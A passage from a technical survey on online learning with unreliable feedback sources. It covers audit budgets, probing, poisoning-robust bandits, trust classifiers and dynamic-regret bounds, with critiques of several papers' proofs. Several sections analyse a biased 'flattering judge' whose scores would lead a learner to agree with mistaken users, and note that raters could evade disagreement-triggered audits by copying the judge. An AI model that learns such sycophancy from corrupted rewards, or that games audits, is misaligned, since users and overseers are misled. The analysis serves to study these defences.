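Without the extra queries, using the cheap judge was no better than always asking the expensive source, but adding them lowered regret by about a fifth.

The improvement in the judge was simulated, however. Lu and colleagues chose a formula that made the judge's bias shrink towards 0.05 as the number of queries grew, and gave the algorithm a valid limit on the bias. They call this a stress test of the theory and don't claim that real judges follow the formula. Someone has to calibrate or retrain a real judge to improve it, which usually requires trusted answers, and the cost of querying the judge would have to include that work. The model also covers only improvement within a known limit, so it doesn't protect the learner from a judge that gets worse.

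### The price of rechecking

When reliability can change, a source that the learner has abandoned may recover, and the learner will find out only if it keeps checking. Suppose the learner has one main source and one abandoned source, can ask only one per round, and loses $\Delta$ in reward whenever it uses the worse of the two. If it probes the abandoned source in a randomly chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, the probes reduce its total reward over $T$ rounds by about $\varepsilon\Delta T$.

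Now suppose the abandoned source becomes the better one $S$ times during the run, and the learner needs $k$ probes to notice. Each time, those probes take $k/\varepsilon$ rounds, and the learner loses about $\Delta$ per round while it waits. The total loss is

$$L(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\Delta T+\frac{Sk\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate and the loss at that rate:

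$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{Sk}{T}},\qquad L(\varepsilon^*)=2\Delta\sqrt{SkT}$$

For 10,000 rounds, four recoveries, 20 probes per recovery and $\Delta=0.2$, the best probing rate is about 9%, which gives a total loss of about 358. Twenty probes are roughly enough to tell 90% accuracy from 70%.

| Probe rate | Loss from probing | Rounds to notice a recovery | Loss from noticing late | Total loss |
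|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,620 |
| 5% | 100 | 400 | 320 | 420 |
| 9% | 180 | 222 | 178 | 358 |
| 20% | 400 | 100 | 80 | 480 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 1,032 |

The learner doesn't need the exact best probing rate, because any rate from 5% to 16% keeps the total within a fifth of the minimum. Probing too rarely increases the total more than probing too often.

If the learner divides its probes among four abandoned sources, it takes four times as long to detect each recovery. The best probing rate then doubles to 18%, and the total loss doubles to about 716.

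Extra queries can greatly reduce the loss from rechecking. If the learner asks its main source as usual and only scores the probe, it pays the query's price for each probe instead of losing $\Delta$. At a price equivalent to 0.02 in reward, the best probing rate for one abandoned source rises to 28% and the total loss falls to about 113.

These figures assume that the learner can score every probe. If it can ask only one source per round and audits follow a random 5% of rounds, it needs about 400 probes to get 20 scores. The best rate is then 40%, and the loss is 1,600. A learner that knows in advance which rounds will have an audit can probe only in those rounds, reducing the loss to 420.

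A learner designed for fixed reliability probes less and less over time. This makes sense if a bad source stays bad, because the learner then gains little new information from each additional probe. Under one common rule, the learner probes at a rate of $c/t$ in round $t$. With $c=50$, it makes about 315 probes in 10,000 rounds and loses 63 on them, compared with a loss of 179 when it probes at a steady rate of 9%.

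If the abandoned source recovers after round 5,000, however, the next 20 probes take

$$5{,}000\left(e^{20/50}-1\right)\approx2{,}460$$

rounds. The learner loses about 490 in that time, more than the steady learner loses in the whole run with four recoveries. If the source recovers after round 7,500, the run ends before the learner has made 20 more probes.

To notice a recovery, the learner must also discount the source's older scores, because they would otherwise outweigh the 20 new ones.

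## Paying for verified answers

Hedge and probing both rely on audits, which require money or expert time, so the learner has to decide how many cases to audit and which ones.

### What a given number of audits buys

*Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a learner that sees the correct answer only when it asks, and can't ask often. The method is essentially Hedge with random audits, where an audit is a request for the correct answer. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner audits with probability $B/T$, so it makes $B$ audits on average, and it changes its trust weights only after an audit.

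Hedge's guarantee applies to the audited rounds, where expected regret is at most $\sqrt{B\ln M/2}$ for $M$ sources. The coin ignores both the case and the reports, which makes the audited rounds a fair sample. Expected regret over all rounds is therefore $T/B$ times as large:

$$\frac TB\sqrt{\frac{B\ln M}{2}}=T\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{2B}}$$

With five sources and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 900 for 100 audits, or 0.09 per round. For 400 audits it is about 450, so halving the bound takes four times as many audits. The bound per round depends on the number of audits and not on the length of the run. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so a better way of choosing which rounds to audit can't improve the worst case by more than a constant factor.

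If each audit costs as much as one unit of reward, the sum of this regret bound and the cost of the audits is smallest at about 270 audits, where the bound is about 545 and the total about 815. The best number of audits grows as $T^{2/3}$, so a run ten times as long needs 4.6 times as many, and the audited share of rounds falls from 2.7% to about 1.3%. These results apply to static regret. If the sources drift, the learner has to keep buying audits.

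### When no unaudited report is safe

Matching the best source helps little if every source is bad. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who sees each action and its reward and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The learner can check the true reward a limited number of times.

An attacker can pick a bad action and report a reward of zero whenever the learner chooses anything else. An efficient learner soon settles on the bad action, so the attacker has to intervene only about $\log T$ times to make regret grow linearly.

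With no limit on the number of audits, about $\log T$ of them over $T$ rounds are enough to undo any attack. The learner audits every trial until it has identified the best action with probability $1-1/T$, then repeats that action and ignores all later reports. Ruling out an action that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $\ln T/\Delta^2$ audits. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 37 audits for a gap of 0.5 and 3,700 for a gap of 0.05, ignoring constant factors.

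Rangi and colleagues prove that if the learner is limited to $B$ audits and the attacker is unlimited, worst-case regret is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$ for $K$ actions. The learner can't reliably detect gaps smaller than about $\sqrt{K/B}$, and it may lose that much in every round. Without an attacker, worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, so the learner can't match that rate under attack if $B$ grows more slowly than $T$.

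The two results are consistent, even though $\log T$ grows far more slowly than $T$. The first fixes the gap as the run grows longer, while the second allows the gap to shrink as the budget grows. A developer who can accept a loss of 0.05 per round can rely on the first result. In the worst case, regret plus the number of audits is at least of order $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in the calculation above.

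Suppose the attacker can alter rewards by at most $C$ in total and must decide on each change before seeing the learner's choice. With $B$ audits to divide among $K$ actions, the Secure-BARBAR algorithm audits the first $B/K$ trials of each action. It later keeps each action's estimated value within a margin of its audited average, which limits the effect of false rewards. For a fixed number of actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret from corruption is of order $\min\{C,\,T/\sqrt B\}$. With 400 audits in 10,000 rounds, $T/\sqrt B$ is 500, so the audits improve the bound only if $C$ is more than about 500. If the attacker sees the choice first, Rangi and colleagues give a similar bound only when the learner knows $C$.

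A consistently biased source is closer to the unlimited attacker. If the flattering judge is off by 0.5 on a fifth of the cases, its total error grows in proportion to $T$ and reaches 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, so guarantees that assume a small fixed $C$ don't cover it.

*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) extends the audit result to $N$ learners that share data. Once they have enough audits to identify the best action, and share conclusions based only on audited rewards, their regret no longer depends on the amount of corruption. Shi also claims that sharing raw reports does up to $N$ times as much harm as sharing totals. This is doubtful, because a learner that records each raw report once ends up with the same totals and averages.

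### Learning where each source can be trusted

The methods against attackers use audits to compare actions directly. An assistant has far too many possible answers for that, so its audits have to show which sources to believe on cases that nobody audits. CESA-LinUCB, the algorithm that Ghasemi and Crowley propose for context-dependent reliability, gives each source a classifier that predicts from the context whether the source is reliable. Each round has four steps:

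1. The learner observes the features $x$ and computes a trust weight $w_m=\sigma(\theta_m^\top x)$ for each source, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
2. It predicts each action's reward by regression on past reports, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest sum.
3. With probability $p$, it receives an audit. It labels each source right or wrong according to whether the source's report is close to the audit's result, and adjusts the classifiers.
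4. It adds all the reports to the regression for the chosen action, each multiplied by its trust weight.

The regression finds the coefficients $\theta_a$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t}\sum_m w_{t,m}\big(y_{t,m}-\theta_a^\top x_t\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta_a\rVert^2$$

where the first sum runs over the rounds in which the learner chose action $a$, and the last term keeps the coefficients small.

One of the two mistakes the classifiers can make is false trust, which means giving a high weight to a source that is biased on the case at hand. More data doesn't reduce the resulting error. Suppose the user is wrong about politics, and a truthful rater and the flattering judge have equal weight. Correcting the user gets an average score of (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and agreeing gets (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6, a tie that remains however much data is added.

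False distrust means giving a good source a low weight. Ghasemi and Crowley show that this wastes data but adds no bias. If the learner keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the useful weight, its regret bound grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt\rho$, so keeping a quarter of the weight doubles the bound. They therefore recommend a cautious threshold for trust.

Their argument holds only if the biased sources have zero weight, and a logistic trust weight is never exactly zero. If the judge's weight is 0.2 and the rater's is 1, correcting scores 0.73 and agreeing scores 0.40. If the learner then wrongly cuts the rater's weight to 0.1, correcting scores 0.53 and agreeing scores 0.70, because the judge now outweighs the rater even though its own weight hasn't changed.

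### The regret bound

Ghasemi and Crowley state that, with high probability, latent regret is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}}\right)+\tilde O\big(d\sqrt T\big)+\epsilon T$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

The first term counts the rounds in which the learner trusts a source it shouldn't. The VC dimension $d_{VC}$ measures how complicated the boundary between a source's reliable and unreliable contexts can be, and equals $d+1$ for a flat boundary in $d$ features. With 20 features, a 5% audit rate and 10,000 rounds, the first term is about 2,050. The second term is the usual regret from learning a linear reward function, which is 2,000 in this example.

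The third term comes from the definition of a reliable source, which allows a bias of up to $\epsilon$. This term may overstate the loss, because small biases can reverse only close decisions. But it grows linearly with the number of rounds, and with $\epsilon=0.05$ it exceeds the first term after about 170,000 rounds.

The first term also assumes fixed boundaries. If the judge's developer changes its model after 10,000 rounds, the classifier has 500 audits of the old judge and none of the new one.

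The first term of the upper bound does not match the lower bound, although Ghasemi and Crowley say it does. Under the lower bound, a learner needs on the order of $1/(p\mu)$ rounds to tell the two worlds apart, where $\mu$ is the share of cases in dispute. If a fifth of cases are in dispute and the learner audits 5% of rounds, that is about 100 rounds, of which 20 are disputed. At an average loss of 0.25 per disputed round, the learner loses about 5 in total, however long the run, while the upper bound keeps growing with $\sqrt T$. The two bounds also depend differently on the audit rate. Setting $B=pT$ in the attacker problem's bound, $T\sqrt{K/B}$, gives a lower bound of the right form, $\sqrt{KT/p}$. It applies where audits return noisy rewards and the unaudited reports reveal nothing about which action is better.

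The proof has a more serious gap. It counts at most 1 for each round in which the learner trusts a bad source, then analyses the other rounds as if that source's reports had never entered the regression. But the algorithm updates the same regression in every round and never removes any reports.

Suppose the learner relies only on the flattering judge for its first 100 or so political rounds, mostly agrees with users who are wrong, and then shifts all its trust to a truthful rater. The regression values correcting at 0.4 and agreeing at 0.9. Each new report on agreeing is 0.3, and it takes 500 of them to bring the average down to 0.4:

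$$\frac{100\times0.9+500\times0.3}{600}=0.4$$

The learner loses another 250 in those rounds, although its trust is now correct. The proof allows for a loss of at most 100 in the first 100 rounds and none afterward. The bonus for uncertainty would lead the learner to try correcting sooner, but how much sooner depends on a setting chosen in the analysis for clean data.

In general, the wrongly trusted reports can add up to a total corruption $C$ of order $\sqrt{Td_{VC}/p}$. Ghasemi and Crowley cite robust algorithms whose regret grows like $C\sqrt T$, and with a $C$ of this size the bound would be linear in $T$. The proof therefore doesn't establish the $\sqrt T$ rate, although a regression whose error grew only in proportion to $C$ might recover it. A learner that keeps its log can refit the regression with trust weights from the latest classifiers, which is easy for a linear model but takes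 a lot of compute for a language model.

### How CESA-LinUCB did in simulation

The experiments used 20 features, five actions and the ten simulated sources described earlier. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100, far below what the formula gives, while the regret of learners that used the mean or the median kept growing. The two honest sources ended up with most of the weight. The sources that lied in half of the contexts got an intermediate weight that changed with the context, which would be impossible with a single weight per source.

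The classifiers failed to find the boundaries at audit rates below about 1%. Results improved steeply up to 5% and then barely changed. Ghasemi and Crowley consider this consistent with the $1/\sqrt p$ term. That term would halve again between 5% and 20%, so if it explains the steep improvement, something else must dominate above 5%.

An important baseline is a learner that ignores the sources and trains only on the audits. Ghasemi and Crowley include it, but they don't report its performance in their written results. CESA-LinUCB would probably beat it. At a 5% audit rate, 5,000 rounds yield 250 audits. Each audit scores all ten sources, so CESA-LinUCB has 250 labels for every trust classifier. The audit-only learner has to divide its 250 labels among five actions, which leaves an average of 50 to fit each action's 20 coefficients.

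### When only some audits are informative

An audit is also wasted if the trusted answer doesn't help the learner choose. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) considers a developer choosing between configurations of an AI system, such as different prompts. The developer deploys a configuration, sees a cheap diagnostic such as the category of the request, and then decides whether to buy the trusted outcome.

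The configurations differ in quality only on some categories. On the rest, the trusted outcome is a coin toss under every configuration. The developer doesn't know which categories these are but has a list of candidate sets, one of which is right. Wu calls this uncertainty about reliability, although the categories differ in how much a trusted answer reveals, not in how accurate any source is.

The fractional hitting number $\tau^*$ measures how thinly the developer has to spread the audits. It is the smallest total weight that can be placed on the categories so that every candidate set contains a weight of at least 1:

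- Eight sets with no category in common each need their own weight of 1, so $\tau^*=8$. At best, the developer can guarantee that an eighth of the audits fall in the right set.
- If all eight sets share one category, auditing only that category covers them all, and $\tau^*=1$.
- If five categories stand in a circle and each neighbouring pair is a candidate, a weight of one half on each category is enough, and $\tau^*=2.5$.

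The number of audits also depends on how hard it is to tell the configurations apart. In Wu's main example, the best configuration stands out by $\Delta$ along one of $d$ unknown dimensions. The developer needs on the order of $d\tau^*/\Delta^2$ audits, because only one in $\tau^*$ of them is informative. With $d=2$, $\tau^*=8$ and $\Delta=0.25$, this is 256 audits. Wu's guarantee also includes a constant and a logarithm, which raise the number to about 6,800 for 10,000 rounds, or two-thirds of all rounds.

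That is the structured case, in which categories recur and the developer can learn which ones matter. In the diffuse case, the informative set could be any selection of a given size from a huge number of categories that almost never repeat. The developer can't identify and discard the useless audits, so they dilute the average difference between configurations from $\Delta$ to $\Delta/\tau^*$. Since the number of audits grows with the inverse square of the difference, the scale becomes $d(\tau^*)^2/\Delta^2$, or 2,048 in the example. Wu proves that no choice of audits can improve on this rate.

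Selective auditing also takes time, because the developer chooses a configuration before seeing the category. If an eighth of the audits must go to a category that appears in 1% of rounds, collecting them all takes an average of 12.5 rounds per audit, and each round uses a configuration that may be bad.

The theory requires complete and correct lists of the candidate sets and of the possible patterns of quality. With exact lists, Wu's adaptive design had about 9% less regret than a design that chose configurations uniformly and audited every round until the budget ran out, but it took nearly five times as long to use up its audits. The theory's upper limit on the chance of choosing wrongly was above 100% in all 24 settings, so the guarantee doesn't explain the improvement.

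With lists learned from data, the advantage mostly disappeared. On JudgeBench, a set of test cases for language-model judges, Wu built the lists from 144 trusted labels. The resulting designs had 12 and 16 times the regret of Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, when it used audits spread evenly over the categories. Choosing the option that looked best in the 144 labels, without any audits, produced zero regret.

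In another replay, the learner had to choose the best of 32 language-model judges for a task about how sentences relate. The categories were three datasets, and the trusted answer was the majority of 100 human annotators, as in Kohli's study. Wu fitted the lists to 591 trusted labels, but nearly all the estimated differences hit the model's maximum, so they could no longer be used to decide which judges to compare. Selective auditing had exactly the same regret as even auditing in every run, but it took about 193 or 387 rounds, depending on the version, to complete 128 audits, while even auditing took 128.

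Wu then ran a revised version. Its regret was 42% lower than Thompson sampling's when each candidate set contained two datasets, but 14% higher when each contained one. The revised version spreads its audits evenly over the datasets, so the improvement can't have come from choosing where to audit.

### Audits as a deterrent

Audits can change what people report, as well as show whether it is true. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who repeatedly gives a resource to one of $K$ people, based on how much each claims to value it. The planner can't charge them, but can audit the winner afterwards and, if the winner lied, exclude them from all later rounds.

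Suppose the planner audits a fixed fraction $p$ of rounds. A person who lies gains at most 1 now and risks losing all future benefit with probability $p$, so anyone who expects to gain more than $1/p$ later does better by being honest. Only people who expect to gain less than that will lie, which limits the regret to $K(K-1)/p$. With five people and a 5% audit rate, the limit is 400 and the planner makes 500 audits in 10,000 rounds.

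Auditing at a fixed rate means too many audits early in the run, when everyone has a lot to lose, and too few near the end. Dai and colleagues propose AdaAudit, which makes the audit probability inversely proportional to what the winner can still expect to gain. That depends on how often each person would win if everyone were honest, which the planner has to estimate from reports that may be dishonest. The mechanism therefore lets the others flag an estimate that looks wrong. With $K$ people, regret is then at most $K^2$ (25 for five people), and the number of audits grows only with $\log T$.

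This doesn't save audits in short runs. If each of the five wins a fifth of the time and a winning claim is worth at least 0.5, the audit probability is 1,040 divided by the number of rounds left, so the planner audits each of the last 1,040 rounds. It needs about 3,400 audits in 10,000 rounds, compared with 500 at a fixed 5% rate, but only about 10,600 in ten million rounds, compared with 500,000. The guarantee is also weaker in one respect, because it shows that some equilibrium has these properties, while the result for fixed rates covers every equilibrium.

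Paid raters resemble the people in this model because they want future work, which suggests auditing a rater more heavily as a contract nears its end. But the people in the model know exactly how much they value the resource, so any difference between claim and audit is a lie. An honest rater makes mistakes and would soon lose the job under a rule that treats every difference as a lie. The threat of losing future work also does not deter a language-model judge that has no stake in future rounds.

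### Where to place the audits

Auditing cases at random gives the learner a fair sample, but often every source is right and the learner gains little. The learner could instead audit cases where the sources disagree or where it is unsure which action is best.

Disagreement between sources is a good guide to which cases to audit when the learner is deciding which source to prefer. If all sources make the same error on a case, their shares of the weight under Hedge stay the same, so auditing that case teaches the learner nothing about their relative quality. Under partial feedback, however, the learner must pay for a second source's report before it knows whether the two disagree.

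Auditing only disagreements distorts the estimates of accuracy. Suppose a judge and a rater each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 800 and are both right on 760. On the other 200, the judge is right 140 times and the rater 60. The judge's accuracy is therefore 90% and the rater's 82%, but a learner that audits only the disagreements would estimate them at 70% and 30%. With those estimates, a log-odds vote would treat the rater as worse than chance and reverse its answers.

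The correction is the importance weighting that Exp3 uses. If the learner audits case $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, it divides the result by $\pi_i$. With $e_{i,m}$ equal to 1 when source $m$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, the estimated error rate over $n$ cases is

$$\hat e_m=\frac1n\sum_{i\text{ audited}}\frac{e_{i,m}}{\pi_i}$$

This is right on average as long as every case has some chance of an audit. The learner has to set each audit probability before it sees the trusted answer, and record that probability. The table compares three ways to allocate about 140 audits among the 1,000 questions.

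| Audit rule | Standard error of the judge's accuracy | Standard error of the judge's lead over the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 14% of all cases | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 50% of disagreements, 5% of agreements | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 70% of disagreements, no agreements | No valid estimate | 0.9 points |

The judge's true lead is 8 points. Concentrating audits on disagreements makes that lead much easier to measure but doesn't improve the estimate of the judge's own accuracy. In the second row, a shared mistake has only a 5% chance of being audited and is counted twenty times if it is audited, which adds noise. In the third row, the learner never finds the 40 cases where both sources are wrong.

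Uncertainty is a worse guide to what to audit when a source is biased, because the bias can make the learner confident. A learner that trusts the flattering judge on politics will be confident in its choices there and use its audits on less certain choices elsewhere. Auditing where trust is uncertain has the same problem, because it stops testing the judge on politics once a classifier gives high confidence that the judge is reliable there.

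A minimum audit rate for every kind of case protects against both problems. Wu's adaptive design similarly draws a quarter of its audits from a fixed plan that covers every candidate set. In his simulations, regret with this safeguard was within 1% of regret without it.

The minimum rate also matters when raters know the rule. If only disagreement triggers an audit, a rater can avoid audits by copying the judge, and the two will then agree even when the judge is wrong.

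## Guarantees when reliability changes

Most of the guarantees so far compare the learner with the best single source or the best fixed rule. Either may perform poorly when the sources' reliability changes. Stronger guarantees compare the learner with a benchmark that changes over time, but they limit how much it can change and assume that the learner sees true losses.

### A benchmark that is itself poor

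When two sources swapped places in the fixed-share example, Hedge had almost no static regret but a dynamic regret of about 40. Static regret can even be negative. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, source A loses 0.1 per round in the first half and 0.5 in the second, and source B does the reverse. Any fixed weighting of the two loses 3,000 in total. A learner that follows A and switches to B 100 rounds after the swap loses 1,040, so its static regret is −1,960.

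Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, measured static regret in simulations of five forecasting models whose quality changed over time. The weights followed a multiplicative update like Hedge's. The models' quality flipped halfway through the run in the sudden case, changed steadily throughout in the gradual case, and went back and forth in the recurring case. The table shows how regret divided by $\sqrt T$ changed as the run grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds.

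| Drift | Half the standard learning rate | Standard rate | Twice the standard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.050 → 0.022 | 0.052 → 0.062 | 0.058 → 0.159 |
| Gradual | 0.051 → 0.012 | 0.051 → 0.030 | 0.054 → 0.085 |
| Recurring | 0.049 → 0.007 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.051 → 0.023 |

The ratio rises with $T$ in three of the nine cells, although Wang writes that it falls in every scenario. In the worst cell, total regret grew from 0.6 to 5.0, nearly as fast as the number of rounds. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound for 1,000 rounds is about 80, but it doesn't confirm $\sqrt T$ growth.

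Recurring drift looks easiest in the table because good and bad periods average out, so no fixed weighting does very well and the learner is compared with a weak benchmark. In a separate test of missed detections, fixed weights did worst under recurring drift, missing 16.0% of positive cases, compared with 12.7% for weights that Wang recomputed on a sliding window. The sliding window's advantage may be fragile, since both methods missed 6.4% in a later test of sudden drift at the default size.

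The benchmark doesn't affect the comparison between learning rates, because all three are measured against the same one. Slower learning did better in every scenario, probably because it kept the weights closer to equal, so a model that became unreliable had less weight to lose.

### Two measures of change

Theorems about dynamic regret need a limit on how much can change. They usually state it for $K$ options, which may be answers or sources, with average rewards $\mu_{t,k}$ between 0 and 1. One measure, $S$, is the number of times these averages change. The other, $V$, adds up the sizes of the changes:

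$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\left|\mu_{t+1,k}-\mu_{t,k}\right|$$

In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) take the largest change in any option's expected reward in each round and add these changes up over all rounds. They call an upper limit on this sum the variation budget.

The rate for $S$ follows from the rate for a fixed problem. Over $n$ rounds without change, the best worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{Kn}$. A learner that knew when the changes came could restart at each one, and with $S+1$ equal stretches its regret would be of order

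$$(S+1)\sqrt{\frac{KT}{S+1}}=\sqrt{K(S+1)T}$$

Papers usually write this as $\sqrt{KST}$. No learner can improve on this order in the worst case, because what it learns in one stretch may be useless in the next. The fixed-share bound and the rechecking calculation grow with $S$ and $T$ in much the same way. For the variation budget, Besbes and colleagues prove that the rate is $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

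The table compares the two formulas for five options and 10,000 rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| What happens to one source's accuracy | $S$ | $V$ | $\sqrt{K(S+1)T}$ | $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 90% to 50% at once | 1 | 0.4 | 316 | 585 |
| Falls from 90% to 50% over 400 rounds | 400 | 0.4 | 4,478 | 585 |
| Alternates between 90% and 50% every 500 rounds | 19 | 7.6 | 1,000 | 1,561 |
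| Moves up or down by 0.1 points every round | 9,999 | 10 | 22,361 | 1,710 |

Counting changes suits an AI judge whose developer occasionally replaces the model, but it is useless for a rater who tires gradually, because every small drop in reliability counts as a change.

### The restart proof

Besbes and colleagues achieve the second rate with Rexp3, a simple algorithm that restarts Exp3 from scratch every $\Delta$ rounds. Their proof splits the regret in each block between restarts into two parts.

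The first part is the learner's regret against the best fixed option in the block. Exp3's guarantee limits this to about $2.6\sqrt{\Delta K\ln K}$.

The second is the loss from sticking to one option while the best one changes. If the averages move by a total of $V_j$ in block $j$, the block's best fixed option is at most $2V_j$ behind the current best option in any round. If another option led it by more than that in some round, that option would have stayed ahead for the whole block and been the best fixed option instead. The loss over the block is therefore at most $2V_j\Delta$.

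Adding up the blocks gives

$$\left(\frac T\Delta+1\right)2.6\sqrt{\Delta K\ln K}+2\Delta V$$

Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. They balance at a block length of order $(K\ln K)^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives the stated rate up to a logarithmic factor. The best window for tracking a single source also shrinks with the two-thirds power of the drift, for the same reason.

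The constants are large. With five options, 10,000 rounds and a total variation of $V=1$, the algorithm restarts about every 930 rounds and the bound is about 4,500, or 0.45 per round. Over a million rounds with the same $V$, the bound falls to 0.09 per round.

### Why drift that never stops is different

The matching lower bound also uses blocks. In each block of $\Delta$ rounds, one randomly chosen option has mean reward $\frac12+\varepsilon$ and the others have mean reward $\frac12$. Finding the better option takes on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/\Delta}$, the block ends before the learner can find it reliably, and the learner loses on the order of $\varepsilon$ per round.

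Each new block uses $\varepsilon$ of the variation budget, so $\varepsilon T/\Delta$ can't exceed $V$. The shortest blocks that satisfy this have length $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, which makes the total loss of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With five options, 10,000 rounds and $V=1$, the blocks last about 800 rounds and the good option is better than the others by only 0.08.

Besbes and colleagues state the bound with a constant of 1/8, which doesn't follow from the value of $\varepsilon$ in their proof. Using a quarter of that value repairs the argument and gives a constant of about 1/17.

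If reliability keeps moving at an average rate $v$, then $V=vT$ and the lower bound is of order $(Kv)^{1/3}T$. This is linear in $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round approaches zero. The blocks in the construction have the same length however long the run is, so the learner is no better informed in round 1,000,000 than in round 10,000. For five options and a drift of 0.001 per round, the repaired bound gives an unavoidable worst-case loss of about 0.01 per round.

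Between these extremes, a budget $V$ that grows as $T^\beta$ gives regret of order $T^{(2+\beta)/3}$. In simulations with two options and 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, Besbes and colleagues found that regret grew as $T^{0.70}$ when $V$ was fixed, close to the predicted 0.67. When $V$ grew as $\sqrt T$, the exponent was 0.92 instead of the predicted 0.83. The formula describes long runs, and these simulations may have been too short to match it.

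### Coping without knowing how much will change

Rexp3 needs $V$ to set its block length, and the $\sqrt{KST}$ calculation assumes that the learner knows when to restart. Auer, Gajane and Ortner showed in 2019 that a learner can reach the $\sqrt{KST}$ rate, up to logarithms, without knowing $S$. Their algorithm eliminates options that look worse but continues to check them at random. A check for a change of size $d$ takes on the order of $1/d^2$ samples, so the algorithm runs longer checks for smaller changes. When it detects a change, it restarts and checks more often from then on, using the number of changes detected so far in place of the unknown $S$.

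Wei and Luo (2021) turned this into a general method. It takes an algorithm that works in a nearly fixed environment and runs copies of it over many different lengths of time, starting them at random times. Short copies can reveal a large, sudden change, while long ones can reveal a slow decline. If the rewards conflict with what the copies predict for a stable environment, the method restarts everything. It achieves the better of the two rates without needing $S$ or $V$ as inputs, and it also works when the right choice depends on context.

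The learner has no reason to react when an abandoned source improves but remains worse than the current one, so Suk and Kpotufe (2022) count only significant changes. A change is significant only when every option has had some stretch of $n$ rounds, since the last significant change, in which it lost more than about $\sqrt{Kn}$ compared with the best option in each round. With five options, one that is 0.4 per round behind the best reaches this threshold after about 31 rounds, and one that is 0.05 behind takes 2,000. As long as one option stays below the threshold, the learner could have used it throughout without losing much. Their algorithm reaches the $\sqrt{KST}$ rate with $S$ counting only significant changes, again without knowing how many there will be.

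### What carries over to sources

All of these theorems assume that the learner observes the true reward plus noise that averages out. If the options are an assistant's answers and the rewards are a judge's scores, the theorems limit only observed regret.

Suppose a judge is truthful until round 5,000, when a new release begins to favour agreement with mistaken users by 0.5. The true rewards haven't changed, so a learner that ignored the new scores would rightly keep correcting users. A learner with a good dynamic guarantee would detect the change and start agreeing with mistaken users, and the better it tracked the scores, the sooner it would make this error.

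The theorems apply if the options are the sources and each loss is a source's error on an audited case, but they then require an audit in every round.

### A derivation for switching sources and random audits

The following bound combines fixed share with the argument for random audits from label-efficient prediction. It is a derivation from those two results, not a published theorem, and it rests on these assumptions:

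- In each round, the learner audits with probability $p$, independently of the case and the reports.
- An audit reveals the true answer, and all $M$ sources report in audited rounds, so the learner sees each source's loss, between 0 and 1.
- The sources' losses don't depend on earlier audits or on their trust weights.
- The learner knows $S$, which here is the number of times the benchmark switches from one source to another.

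The learner applies the fixed-share update only after an audit. There are about $pT$ audited rounds, and the benchmark switches at most $S$ times among them, so expected regret on those rounds is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{pT}{2}A},\qquad A=(S+1)\ln M+S\ln\frac{epT}{S}$$

As in label-efficient prediction, the audited rounds are a fair sample, so dividing by $p$ gives the bound for all rounds:

$$\text{dynamic regret}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{T}{2p}\,A}$$

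With five sources, 10,000 rounds, four switches and a 5% audit rate, the bound is about 1,770. Auditing every round would reduce it to about 470. If each audit uses up one unit of reward, the sum of the bound and the reward spent on audits is lowest at about 680 audits, where it is about 2,230. With no switches, the best number of audits was 270 and the sum was 815.

In a long run, what matters is the number of audits between switches. If there are $n$ of them on average, the bound per round is about

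$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\ln(Mn)}{2n}}$$

For five sources, 100 audits per switch guarantee a loss of at most 0.19 per round. Guaranteeing 0.05 takes about 2,050 audits per switch, so at a 5% audit rate the best source would have to stay the same for about 41,000 rounds. If the learner tracked ten equally common topics separately, each topic would need its own 2,050 audits, which would take about 410,000 rounds.

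For gradual drift, the learner can restart Hedge every $\Delta$ rounds. The restart proof then gives a bound of

$$\frac32\left(\frac{2V\ln M}{p}\right)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

where $V$ measures changes in the sources' average losses. For five sources, 10,000 rounds and $V=1$, this is about 1,030 with an audit in every round and 2,790 at a 5% rate.

If only one source reports per round, importance weighting multiplies the switching bound by about $2\sqrt M$. In the example, the bound rises from 1,770 to about 7,900 out of a possible 10,000, so it guarantees almost nothing at this audit rate. Like the bounds for Hedge, these bounds don't show how good the assistant becomes.

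### A budget for wrong reports

Another approach allows some reports to be wrong but assumes a limit on their total error. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) studied an adversary who can change rewards by at most $C$ in total. Their algorithm runs several copies of a standard method and chooses among them at random, some far less often than others. If $C=200$, a copy that runs in one round out of 200 encounters only about one unit of corruption on average, so it can still identify bad options. When a rarely used copy eliminates an option, the copies used more often drop it too. The regret bound grows in proportion to $C$, and the learner doesn't need to know $C$ in advance.

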